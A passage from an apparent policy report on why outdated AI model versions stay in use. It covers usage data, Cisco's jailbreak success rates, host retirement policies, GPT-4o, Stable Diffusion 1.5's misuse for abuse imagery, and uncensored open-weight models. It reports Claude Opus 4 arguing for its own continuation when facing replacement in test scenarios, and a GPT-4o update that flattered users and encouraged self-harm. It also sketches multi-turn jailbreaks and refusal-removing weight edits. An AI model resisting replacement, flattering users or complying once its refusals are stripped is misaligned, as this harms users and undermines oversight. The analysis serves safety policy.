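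The same data show that availability can be a poor guide to use. A fair number of hosts offered another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B, but it got little traffic, so counting hosts would have made it look popular.

Li and colleagues suggest that customers stay with versions they have already tested, as customers who pin closed models do. But the study covers a single quarter and only the traffic visible to AI Ping, so it doesn't show whether users were staying with the old versions or gradually leaving them.

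More recent data suggest that at least one old open-weight model has stayed in use. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, then about a year old, still processed 36% as many daily tokens on OpenRouter as Opus 4.8, the investor Tunguz reported in *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle*. Tunguz attributes this to buyers who care more about cost or speed than about getting the best answer. They have little reason to switch when a more capable model comes out.

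Li and colleagues also point out that hosts put different safety filters around the same model and may compress it differently, so a jailbreak that works on DeepSeek-V3.1 at one host might fail at another.

### What downloads can show

Downloads are the best available record of interest in open-weight models that people run themselves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used the complete weekly download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face counted at most one download per user, per model, per day, so that repeated automated downloads would not inflate the total. The researchers excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

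Models from before 2023 had a disproportionate share of raw downloads. The researchers attributed much of this to automated software that fetches old models without really using them. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M as part of its own testing.

To remove such downloads, the main analysis counts only downloads of models less than a year old when downloaded. This is reasonable for a study of which developers are gaining influence, but it makes the main results almost useless for measuring how much people use old models. If a company downloaded a 14-month-old chatbot model and built a product on it, the filter would remove that download along with the automated ones. A second analysis without the age limit leaned heavily towards old models that classify text or match it to images. Those are mostly not chatbots,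 and jailbreaks in the sense used here hardly apply to them.

The filter also counts some old models as new. Stable-diffusion-v1-5, an image generator first released in 2022, ranks second in the study's list of the most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4% of downloads. The entry is presumably a later upload of the same weights. A separate archive copy had another 1.1%. Counting by upload date therefore misses some old weights that remain popular.

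Even a perfect count of downloads would not measure use. A company might download a model once and use it to answer millions of requests, while a thousand hobbyists might download it, try it briefly and delete it. People also share copies without downloading them again from Hugging Face. The researchers say downloads do not measure deployments or requests, and treat them as a sign of attention and reuse. Scanning the internet for publicly reachable model servers would come closer to counting running copies, but would miss servers behind company firewalls and models on people's laptops.

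Many users download models from accounts that repackage them to run on ordinary computers, rather than from the developer. One such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads of models created in that last year, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. If a developer published safer weights, repackagers would have to pass them on before many of those users could get them.

### How vulnerable the open-weight models are

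Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight open-weight models for the network equipment company Cisco in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (November 2025). They first sent each model 1,024 separate harmful or manipulative prompts. Then they had another AI model hold conversations with each one, usually of five to ten turns, adapting to its answers. They used five strategies to pursue 96 harmful goals in these conversations. An attack succeeded if the tested model ended up doing what the attack was designed to make it do.

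| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |

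On average, 13% of the single prompts succeeded, compared with 64% of the conversations. A company that tested Qwen3-32B only with single prompts would have thought it fairly safe.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks in the conversations and judged whether they had worked. It was already old and weak in 2025, so a better attacker might have succeeded more often, and a better judge might have rejected some of the successes. Cisco warns of errors in both directions. It also reports 499 conversations across all models, or about 62 for each, but 96 goals and five strategies would make 480 combinations, so it is unclear whether 499 is the total or the number per model. Cisco also sells software that protects AI models from such attacks, and it recommends buying that kind of product in its report.

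Gemma's low score may overstate its safety. Cisco credits Google's attention to safety, but Gemma 3 1B is by far the smallest of the eight models, and *JailMeter* found that small models sometimes look safer because they cannot follow a complicated attack. Cisco did not test a larger Gemma model, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Several of the weaker models were widely available or heavily used. In the same quarter as Cisco's report, 23 of the 29 hosts that Li and colleagues observed offered DeepSeek-V3.1, and Qwen3-32B was among the models with the most requests. Jailbreaks worked on both models most of the time. The evidence is less direct for OpenAI's open models, because Cisco tested GPT-OSS-20b, but the model with heavy traffic on OpenRouter in 2026 was the larger GPT-OSS-120b, which may behave differently.

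Anyone who has downloaded the weights of any of the eight models can keep running them. Whether their users face the success rates in the table depends on what other safeguards are in place. The Cisco researchers did not know what other safeguards, if any, were present during their tests, and they note that Meta expects businesses using Llama to add protections. Attacks should succeed less often against a business that does so than the table suggests, but probably not against someone running the weights at home without added safeguards.

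### Why misuse is so hard to count

None of these sources measures how often people misuse old versions. Aubakirova and colleagues could not see what users wrote or what the models answered. They did have topic labels, which OpenRouter generated automatically for about 0.25% of prompts and responses, but a label such as "programming" does not show whether somebody was writing a web page or ransomware. The labels also cover only customers who agreed to the labelling in return for a discount, and people planning something illegal would presumably not agree. The labelling software reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so it would tend to miss a jailbreak that develops late in a long conversation.

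Developers can see more, at least on their own servers. Anthropic's statement that adult and romantic role-play makes up less than 0.1% of conversations is closer to a measure of misuse than anything from OpenRouter or Ramp. But Bianews dates the research behind it to July 2025, before Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so the figure cannot describe how people use those two models. It also includes role-play that may have stayed within the rules, possibly much of the total.

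If that share did apply to the 1.17 million requests that Opus 4.6 handled on OpenRouter in one day, up to about 1,170 of them would have been for such role-play. The real number could be much lower, because many requests now come from agents doing office or coding work. It could also be higher, because people who want explicit material may seek out the version that produces it. Once jailbreaks for an old version are public, its remaining users may include more people who stayed because of them, and an average across all Claude models would not show this.

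Outsiders usually have no record of how downloaded copies are used. A researcher can measure how often a jailbreak works on Llama 3.3 in a laboratory, but not how often people try it on their own copies.

How reassuring low use is depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with ransomware needs only one model that is available, capable enough and easy to jailbreak, however few other people use it. Low use is more reassuring when the victims are ordinary users, such as a teenager who drifts into sexual role-play in an app or a shop with a customer-service chatbot that a prankster manipulates. They are at risk only if a business has put a vulnerable version into its product, so fewer people are exposed when fewer businesses still do this.

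## How companies retire the models they host

A company that hosts a model can end ordinary use of an old version by switching it off, usually after giving notice. Deprecation is the announcement that a version will be retired, normally with a date, and retirement is when it stops answering ordinary requests. Until then, the version and its jailbreaks work as before. Many customers, like most of the applications in *When the Model Retires*, do nothing until retirement, so the retirement date often determines how long people keep using a vulnerable version.

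### Written policies

Notice periods protect customers whose software would otherwise break without warning. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image models, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also promised as much notice as reasonably possible in those cases, but the November version omitted that promise. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and mentions no safety exception.

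When Microsoft launches a model on Foundry, it sets a retirement date, usually 18 months later, and reminds customers at least 60 days before that date. It does not extend the date but can bring it forward through an "emergency retirement" if it finds security or compliance problems. For models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model.

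Google has separate rules for Google Cloud and its developer API. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. For the developer API, *Gemini deprecations* defines deprecation as the announcement that support has ended and that shutdown will follow in the near future. Neither set of rules commits Google to a minimum number of days' notice. The table gives the Microsoft and Google Cloud rules as they stood in May 2026.

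| Host | Stages | Minimum notice | Safety exception | Access after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active, deprecated, shutdown | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; about 2 weeks for previews | Yes | Sometimes, on dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | Active, legacy, deprecated, retired | 60 days | None written | Opus 3 only, so far |
| Google, developer API | Deprecated, shut down | None stated | None written | Some requests go to a successor |
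| Google Cloud | Stable, retired | None stated | None written | None |
| Microsoft | Preview, generally available, legacy, deprecated, retired | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Yes | None |
| AWS | Active, legacy, end of life | 6 months or 45 days | Only for GPT-6.1 Sol | By private arrangement with the developer |

The word "legacy" means different things in these policies. A legacy model on Bedrock already has an end date, while a legacy model at Anthropic gets no more updates and might be deprecated later.

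Companies with gaps in the safety column may still be able to remove a model quickly. Anthropic has no written safety exception, yet it took Fable 5 offline within hours in June 2026. AWS follows OpenAI's terms for GPT-6.1 Sol, including the safety exception, and its general contract may well let it remove other models quickly too. But customers who read only the lifecycle pages would learn that OpenAI and Microsoft might shorten the notice for safety reasons, and not that Anthropic might.

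Retirement doesn't always end access. OpenAI may sell a customer reserved servers that keep running a version after its shutdown date, and AWS allows customers and developers to make private deals for continued access. A company with enough money could therefore keep using a version with known vulnerabilities after everyone else had lost access, though the developer would know which company was using it.

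### Notice in practice

Anthropic gave customers 60 to 62 days' notice in its six retirement announcements between December 2025 and November 2026, little more than its 60-day minimum. Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Some older models got much longer, including Claude 2 with 181 days and Opus 3 with 189.

Google can retire models faster. According to its release notes, it gave 11 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, and 15 days for several video models in June. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for them to newer models the same day. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks. Customers who had followed Google's advice to use a specific stable model got a newer model when they requested the old one by name.

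A switch like that is very effective against a jailbreak that works only on the old version, because it removes that version even from software that nobody maintains. But it gives customers no time to test the replacement, which could have its own faults.

Microsoft takes a similar but slower approach, automatically moving many customers to the replacement when a version retires, on a schedule it publishes in advance. Customers can opt out, but their software then stops working on the retirement date. Those with reserved capacity must move themselves. Anthropic never switches models for its customers, so requests to a retired Claude version return an error.

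AWS promises at least six months between a model's move to legacy status and its end, according to *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026. AWS fell short of this in parts of Asia, where Claude 3 Haiku and several older Sonnet models became legacy on 10 October 2026 and were due to end on 13 November, 34 days later. AWS gives no reason on the page. It had already ended Claude 3 Haiku in most other regions in September, after the full six months, which may have given customers in Asia some warning.

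### Separate dates on partner clouds

A model can stay in use elsewhere for months after its developer retires it. The retirement dates that AWS sets for Claude models on Bedrock are often much later than Anthropic's own.

| Model | Retired by Anthropic | End date on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 in Canada |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026 in parts of Asia |
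| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 |

A jailbreak for Opus 4.1 published in September 2026 would not have put users of Anthropic's API at risk, because Anthropic had retired the model there in August. Existing Bedrock customers could have kept using the model for another four months, although AWS may cut off customers who haven't used a legacy model for 15 days. AWS doesn't offer legacy models to new customers.

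For these older models, AWS also lets the developer raise the price after at least three months of legacy status. A higher price gives customers a reason to stop using them early, and it lets the developer earn more from each request to a version it no longer sells on its own API.

A company's services can list different retirement schedules for the same model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked why Google's cloud service listed 20 October 2026 for the model while the developer API listed no shutdown date.

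Cloud companies also set their own retirement dates for other developers' models, including models whose weights are public. Microsoft retired xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 Fast on 1 May 2026, and planned to retire DeepSeek-V3.1 that July. AWS will keep DeepSeek-V3.1 on Bedrock until 30 March 2027. Cisco's conversational attacks usually worked on this model, so the eight-month difference matters, although customers could get the same weights from many other hosts.

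### Opus 4.6 after the jailbreak report

TechCrunch's report on Opus 4.6 appeared around 22 August 2026. If Anthropic had announced the model's retirement that day and given the minimum 60 days' notice, it could have switched off Opus 4.6 on its own platforms around 21 October.

But Anthropic had published 5 February 2027 as the earliest date it would retire Opus 4.6, which was 167 days after the report. Anthropic seems to set these dates one year after a model's release so that customers know how long they can rely on it. It labels the dates tentative, and its policy doesn't cover whether a safety problem could bring one forward. Retiring Opus 4.6 in October would at least have upset customers who had planned around February.

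On 3 December, Anthropic still listed Opus 4.6 as active, which it defines as "fully supported and recommended for use". It had given no notice of retirement. To switch the model off on 5 February, it would have to give notice by 7 December.

Retiring Opus 4.6 could easily take longer. Anthropic gave notice for Opus 4.1 two months before the first anniversary of the date in the model's identifier, and retired it on that anniversary. It gave notice for Sonnet 4.5 just after that model's own anniversary and retired it two months later. If Anthropic treats Opus 4.6 like Sonnet 4.5, the model will last until early April 2027, more than seven months after TechCrunch's report. AWS had not scheduled an end date for Opus 4.6 on Bedrock by mid-October, so under its six-month rule the model should stay there until at least mid-April.

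The same jailbreak worked on Haiku 4.5, and the published date doesn't explain why that model is still in service. Its earliest retirement date was 15 October 2026, so Anthropic could have given sixty days' notice in August and retired it just after that date without breaking any expectation. Anthropic probably lacked a good replacement at the time, because the next Haiku model, Haiku 5.5, seems to have come out only on 7 October. But two months after that release, Haiku 4.5 was still active and had no retirement date.

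Anthropic had called the harm low, and a company that believes this has little reason to disrupt its customers. Still, the dates show that ordinary retirement is a slow response to a jailbreak. Even if Anthropic had retired Opus 4.6 as fast as its policy allows, people could have kept using it for two months.

### GPT-4o

Retiring a popular model can take several decisions. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after paying users complained. They told OpenAI that they needed more time to move some of their work, such as developing creative ideas, and that they liked the model's warmth and conversational style.

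OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. ChatGPT is so large that 0.1% of its users is still a lot of people, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of them would find the loss frustrating.

Some critics thought users' attachment to GPT-4o was itself a reason to retire it. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the model's training had made it especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. On this view, the campaign to save the model showed how strongly it had shaped its users' behaviour. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over GPT-4o, but in its January announcement it gave low usage and better replacements as the reasons for retiring the model, and didn't mention safety.

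The February date applied only to ChatGPT, but some customers thought it also applied to other services. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum whether a business's software was about to stop working. The answer was that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, had its own dates, which also depended on the type of service the customer had bought. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives another date for business and education customers, who kept GPT-4o for a while inside custom versions of ChatGPT.

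| Where people used GPT-4o | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chats | 13 February 2026 |
| Azure, standard service, two older versions | 31 March 2026 |
| Custom GPTs for business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| Azure, other services | 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, May 2024 version | 23 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, last two versions | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure, fine-tuned versions | 1 October 2027 |

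On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will stop serving both the original versions of GPT-4o and fine-tuned ones, which customers have trained further on their own examples. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions running until October 2027, when GPT-4o will be more than three years old. Microsoft's dates in the table come from schedules it published in May and June 2026, so it may have changed the later dates since.

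OpenAI's last API notice was shorter than the six-month rule requires. OpenAI dated it 14 October 2026 and set the shutdown for 14 January 2027, 92 days later. Six months would have run until 14 April. The rule was already on the company's website in August, before it announced the shutdown of these two versions. OpenAI had also followed the rule for comparable models, giving exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1.

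Two parts of the policy might allow three months. One is the shorter period for specialised variants, but OpenAI's examples are chat, coding and research variants, and GPT-4o is a general model. The other is the exception for safety or compliance. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports the same shortfall and notes that the entry gives no reason for it. OpenAI either used the exception without saying so or did not keep its promise. The date had not changed by 26 November, when Digital Matters checked it again for *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

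The shorter notice is hard on small organisations. Digital Matters warned that a website's chatbot or search feature set up in 2024 or 2025 and left unchanged may still use GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's suggested replacement, GPT-6 Luna, works through a problem before answering, which can slow responses and break older plugins. The last weeks before the shutdown also fall over Christmas and New Year.

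Still, the case shows that OpenAI can retire a widely used model in half the time its policy promises, so the six-month rule would be a weak excuse for leaving a seriously vulnerable version online.

### Reasons to retire a model and reasons to keep it

Cost is the main reason companies give for retiring models. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. The blogger thezvi explains these costs in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. The company has to keep each old model compatible with its current systems. It must also either leave a copy running for the few people who might want it, which is expensive, or start one on request, which is slow and also costs money. Accepting slower or less reliable service would reduce the cost, but outsiders don't know by how much.

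An old model runs on chips that a new one could use. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users.

OpenAI has more often cited simplicity. It said it was dropping one group of models in September 2025 because their usage was declining, and another in April 2026 to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that every extra model needs support, testing and safety monitoring. Companies rarely make this last point, but it matters for jailbreaks because a safety team that can test each new jailbreak on four versions will probably have to leave some out if it has twenty.

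Customers mostly want their software to keep working. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum about the April announcement, one complaint was that customers would lose fine-tuned versions they had spent a long time adjusting. Another was that reliability and simpler selection didn't justify shutting down models people had depended on for years. A third was that an older speech model was still necessary because a newer one didn't follow instructions properly.

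One customer in that discussion expected to move to Mistral or to Chinese or open-source models rather than fine-tune with OpenAI again. If many did this, retirement could backfire as a safety measure, because OpenAI's classifiers don't cover a model that a business has downloaded and OpenAI can't switch it off. One comment doesn't show that many customers do this, but people who want a model that never changes have a reason to prefer one they can download.

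Researchers have a different complaint. Once a company switches off a model, researchers outside the company can no longer compare it with its successors or repeat earlier experiments on it, including those on jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) adds two less familiar reasons for caution, the first of which is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes behaved in worrying ways when the scenario gave it no other option. Anthropic thinks handling retirement in ways models find less concerning may reduce this behaviour.

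The other reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The software developer Simon Willison, whom thezvi quotes, dismissed both reasons as "bizarre science fiction", though he fully supported archiving the weights. thezvi replies that the safety argument doesn't depend on models having feelings, because later models will learn from their training data how a company treated earlier ones and may act on it.

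Neither argument requires a company to keep a vulnerable version open to the public. If the company stores the weights instead, it can run the model again later, and no user is at risk in the meantime.

### Preserved weights and Opus 3

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement but requested more support for users who had come to value particular models.

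thezvi noted that the promise ends if Anthropic ceases to exist, and suggested that the company could arrange for somebody else to take over the weights. Some people wanted Anthropic to publish the weights of retired models instead. thezvi thought this unreasonable because it would give away trade secrets. Publishing the weights would also mean that nobody, including Anthropic, could switch the model off.

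Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but left it on Claude.ai for all paying users. Companies and researchers can apply to use it through the API, and Anthropic said it intended to approve applications liberally. It chose Opus 3 because many users were fond of the model and researchers found it unusually interesting. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter in response to its request for somewhere to publish its reflections. The company has not promised to do the same for later models.

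Opus 3 was therefore still in use when TechCrunch reproduced the multi-turn jailbreak on it in August, more than seven months after its official retirement. The danger is probably modest, because a model from March 2024 can add little to what an attacker could get from newer ones, and Claude's users are supposed to be adults. But a model may still be available after its developer's status page lists it as "retired".

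Requiring customers to apply for access seems a sensible arrangement for old models with known weaknesses. Anthropic can learn who wants the model and why, and can withdraw one customer's access without affecting the rest. Leaving the model on Claude.ai for anyone with a paid plan does much less to keep out people who want it for its jailbreaks.

### Whether a jailbreak has ever ended a version

No company is publicly known to have retired a hosted model version because of a jailbreak. When OpenAI's notices give a reason, it is reliability, simplicity or falling usage, and Anthropic's policy refers to capacity. Google's notices mostly name only the replacement. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June was the closest case, but it followed a government order and lasted less than three weeks.

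The record is too incomplete to rule out safety as a reason for retiring models. Many notices give no reason, and a company might not want to reveal that an old model is easy to jailbreak while customers are still using it. GPT-4o's shortened notice is consistent with a safety motive, but a shortage of chips or a wish to stop maintaining the GPT-4 series would explain it just as well.

There are also good reasons not to retire a model over a jailbreak. A company can put a classifier in front of an old version in far less than 60 days. Retirement breaks every customer's software because of what a few people do with the model, and it sends those customers to newer versions that have their own jailbreaks. Retirement makes the most sense when the newer version is clearly safer, the harm is serious, and a classifier can't stop the jailbreak without blocking a lot of legitimate work.

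Hosts could also close a vulnerable version to new customers and let existing customers keep using it for a while. They already do this with older models. Microsoft closes models to new customers 12 months after launch, AWS does so at the start of the legacy period, and Google Cloud does so a month before retirement. Google's restriction on the Gemini 2.5 models shows that a host can do this without setting a retirement date.

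If Anthropic had done this with Opus 4.6 in August, somebody who read about the jailbreak and opened an account to try it would have found the model unavailable. Existing business software would have kept working. That person could easily have reached the model through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which is already a customer, unless the reseller applied the same restriction. The measure also would not have protected a teenager using an app that a long-standing customer had built on the old version.

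## What can be withdrawn once model weights are public

A company that hosts a model can withdraw a bad release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI published a few months later. OpenAI could delete the official download, but it couldn't stop people from using copies they already have.

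### From the official release to private copies

Developers usually publish weights on a page in a repository such as Hugging Face. They control the page, so they can delete the files, post a warning about a jailbreak, or put a safer version beside the old one. They can also require people to log in before downloading, so they know whom to warn later. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of altered open-weight models, used such a login for some of its own releases, recording who downloaded the weights but approving everyone automatically.

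Anyone who has the weights can upload them again from another account. These copies, called mirrors, may lack the login requirement that the developer set. The developer can ask the repository to remove a mirror that breaks the licence, but many licences allow people to share copies.

Other users compress the model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for many laptops. A safer version reaches these users only after somebody compresses it too.

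Derivative models, which people make by modifying the published weights, are even further from the developer's control. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of Hugging Face downloads were of models that had been modified at least twice. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer's safety tests cover only the model it released, and nobody has to test a derivative before using it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes ways to trace derivatives that are still under development, including methods that infer a model's parent from its weights and watermarks that survive some modification. These could help a developer work out whom to warn, but they wouldn't let it change or disable the derivatives.

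At the end of the chain, somebody runs the model on their own computer, possibly without an internet connection.

| Stage | What the developer can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | Delete the files, post a warning, offer a safer version | Get back copies people have downloaded |
| Mirrors | Ask the repository to remove copies that break the licence | Remove them itself |
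| Compressed copies | Publish a compressed copy of the safer version | Make others replace the old copies |
| Derivative models | Trace some of them and warn whoever maintains them | Apply its fix to them |
| Local use | Publicise the problem | Monitor use, add a classifier, switch the copy off |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, whereas a host can apply one for all its users. A warning or a safer version can still do a lot of good when users want to be safe. For example, a business running a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model has good reason to install a better version if it hears about one.

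### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, shows how little a withdrawal can achieve. The New York company Runway released the model in October 2022. People don't need a jailbreak to misuse it, because its main safeguard was a separate program that checked finished images for sexual content, and anyone running the model could leave it out.

In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion to make child sexual abuse images. That December, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported finding many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset from which Stable Diffusion's training images came. Thiel recommended ending distribution, where feasible, of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked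 safety measures.

The official copy stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. In August 2024, David Evan Harris and David Willner asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, then the site's most downloaded image generator. They wrote in *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024) that the company did not answer directly. The model then disappeared, and Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model.

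According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway deleted the model on Thursday 29 August and called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer actively maintained. Harris had contacted Runway days earlier, so outside pressure probably played a part, but the company's explanation did not mention child abuse.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives. It said it would remove the original only if there was evidence of misuse. In November, Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reported that neither Civitai nor GitHub seemed to have followed Runway's example.

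Other users also put the model back on Hugging Face. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, posted by a user called flishh, describes its contents as a mirror of Runway's deprecated repository. Another user posted *Stable Diffusion v1.5* as an archive copy. When a user called aki0327 complained on Hugging Face's forum that Runway's page returned an error, somebody replied with the address of a repository with the same content.

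*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) listed Stable Diffusion 1.5 as one of the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face, months after Runway deleted the original copy. DeepInfra also hosts the model (*stable-diffusion-v1-5*), so users don't need a computer that can run it.

A safer version did not displace Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power behind 1.5, released version 2.0 a month later, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) used three search terms to look for sexual content associated with each generation, and found more than 179,000 results for the 1.x models and 128 for the 2.x models. Some of that gap may reflect how few people used 2.x. But Stability AI's later SDXL model had over 300,000 results, so people who wanted explicit images either stayed on the old version or waited for a newer one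 that would make them.

The original model mattered less once people had built derivatives of it. Thorn found that the most popular tools for making abuse images in dark-web communities were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult sexual images. It thought that proper data cleaning by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had also cleaned their data, though it still considered such cleaning essential. Its findings are a good argument for acting early, since people had 22 months to copy and modify the model before Runway deleted it.

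### Licences that tell users to update

Runway did have a contractual way to move people to a newer version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets people use and modify the model but forbids certain harmful uses. The licence also requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". Google's earlier terms for its Gemma models contained a similar requirement.

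There is no public record of anyone enforcing either clause. Even these licences' bans on harmful uses, which are better known, are legally uncertain. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) says that nobody has standardised them or tested them in court.

A licence term requiring users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version would be difficult to enforce. The developer usually can't see who is running the old version, and it would also have to show which version was the latest. Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Stability AI published 2.0 and told IEEE Spectrum that it had never released or maintained 1.5. A user could fairly argue that 2.0 was another company's model. A business could also argue that "reasonable efforts" did not include installing a version that broke its product. The licence is unlikely to deter someone who uses the model to commit a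 serious crime.

The clause might still persuade a company whose lawyers read licences carefully, but complying would not always make the company safer. In Mitra's tests, attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2, so a user who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would have had a more vulnerable model. A better clause would name the faulty version and the one that fixes it.

Many current licences don't restrict which version of a model people use. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Neither that licence nor the widely used Apache 2.0 licence restricts use or requires updates. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that such permissive licences accounted for a falling share of downloads, while the share under licences with acceptable-use policies was growing. Those policies generally cover what people do with a model and let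 them choose the version.

Use policies have some effect. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* did not publish its altered copies of Gemma 2 because Google's policy for Gemma forbids attempts to get around safety filters. The study could release altered copies of other models under Apache 2.0. But other people had already uploaded Gemma 2 models with refusals removed, so the policy restrained a careful researcher without making such models unavailable.

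### Models with refusals removed

The study is about a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. People call the altered models "abliterated" or "uncensored." A jailbreak has to get past a model's refusals each time, but this change is permanent and carries over to every later copy of the altered model.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose repository names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". It found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025, after excluding image generators and other unrelated models.

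The number of different models is smaller than 8,608, because many repositories hold compressed copies of a model that somebody else altered. One account, mradermacher, had 1,593 of these repositories. The search terms also included "roleplay", which must have brought in some models whose makers were not particularly interested in removing refusals. But the search would have missed altered models that nobody had labelled.

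Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts, covering subjects such as fraud and disinformation. Nearly all were plain requests with no jailbreak attempt. GPT-5 judged the answers. In a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time on whether a model had complied. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

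The averages compare different groups of models, so they don't show exactly how much each alteration changed its original. One unaltered model, a small DeepSeek derivative, already complied with 39% of the prompts. Still, a gap of 60 percentage points is too large for the choice of models to explain. Size made no consistent difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. People can therefore get this level of compliance from a model that runs on a good home computer.

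In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) tried to separate original alterations from repackaged copies. It found 3,471 originals published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the alterations came out, and about 338 a month afterwards. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the repositories and nobody checked its sorting against human judgments, but the increase after November is too large to be explained by sorting errors.

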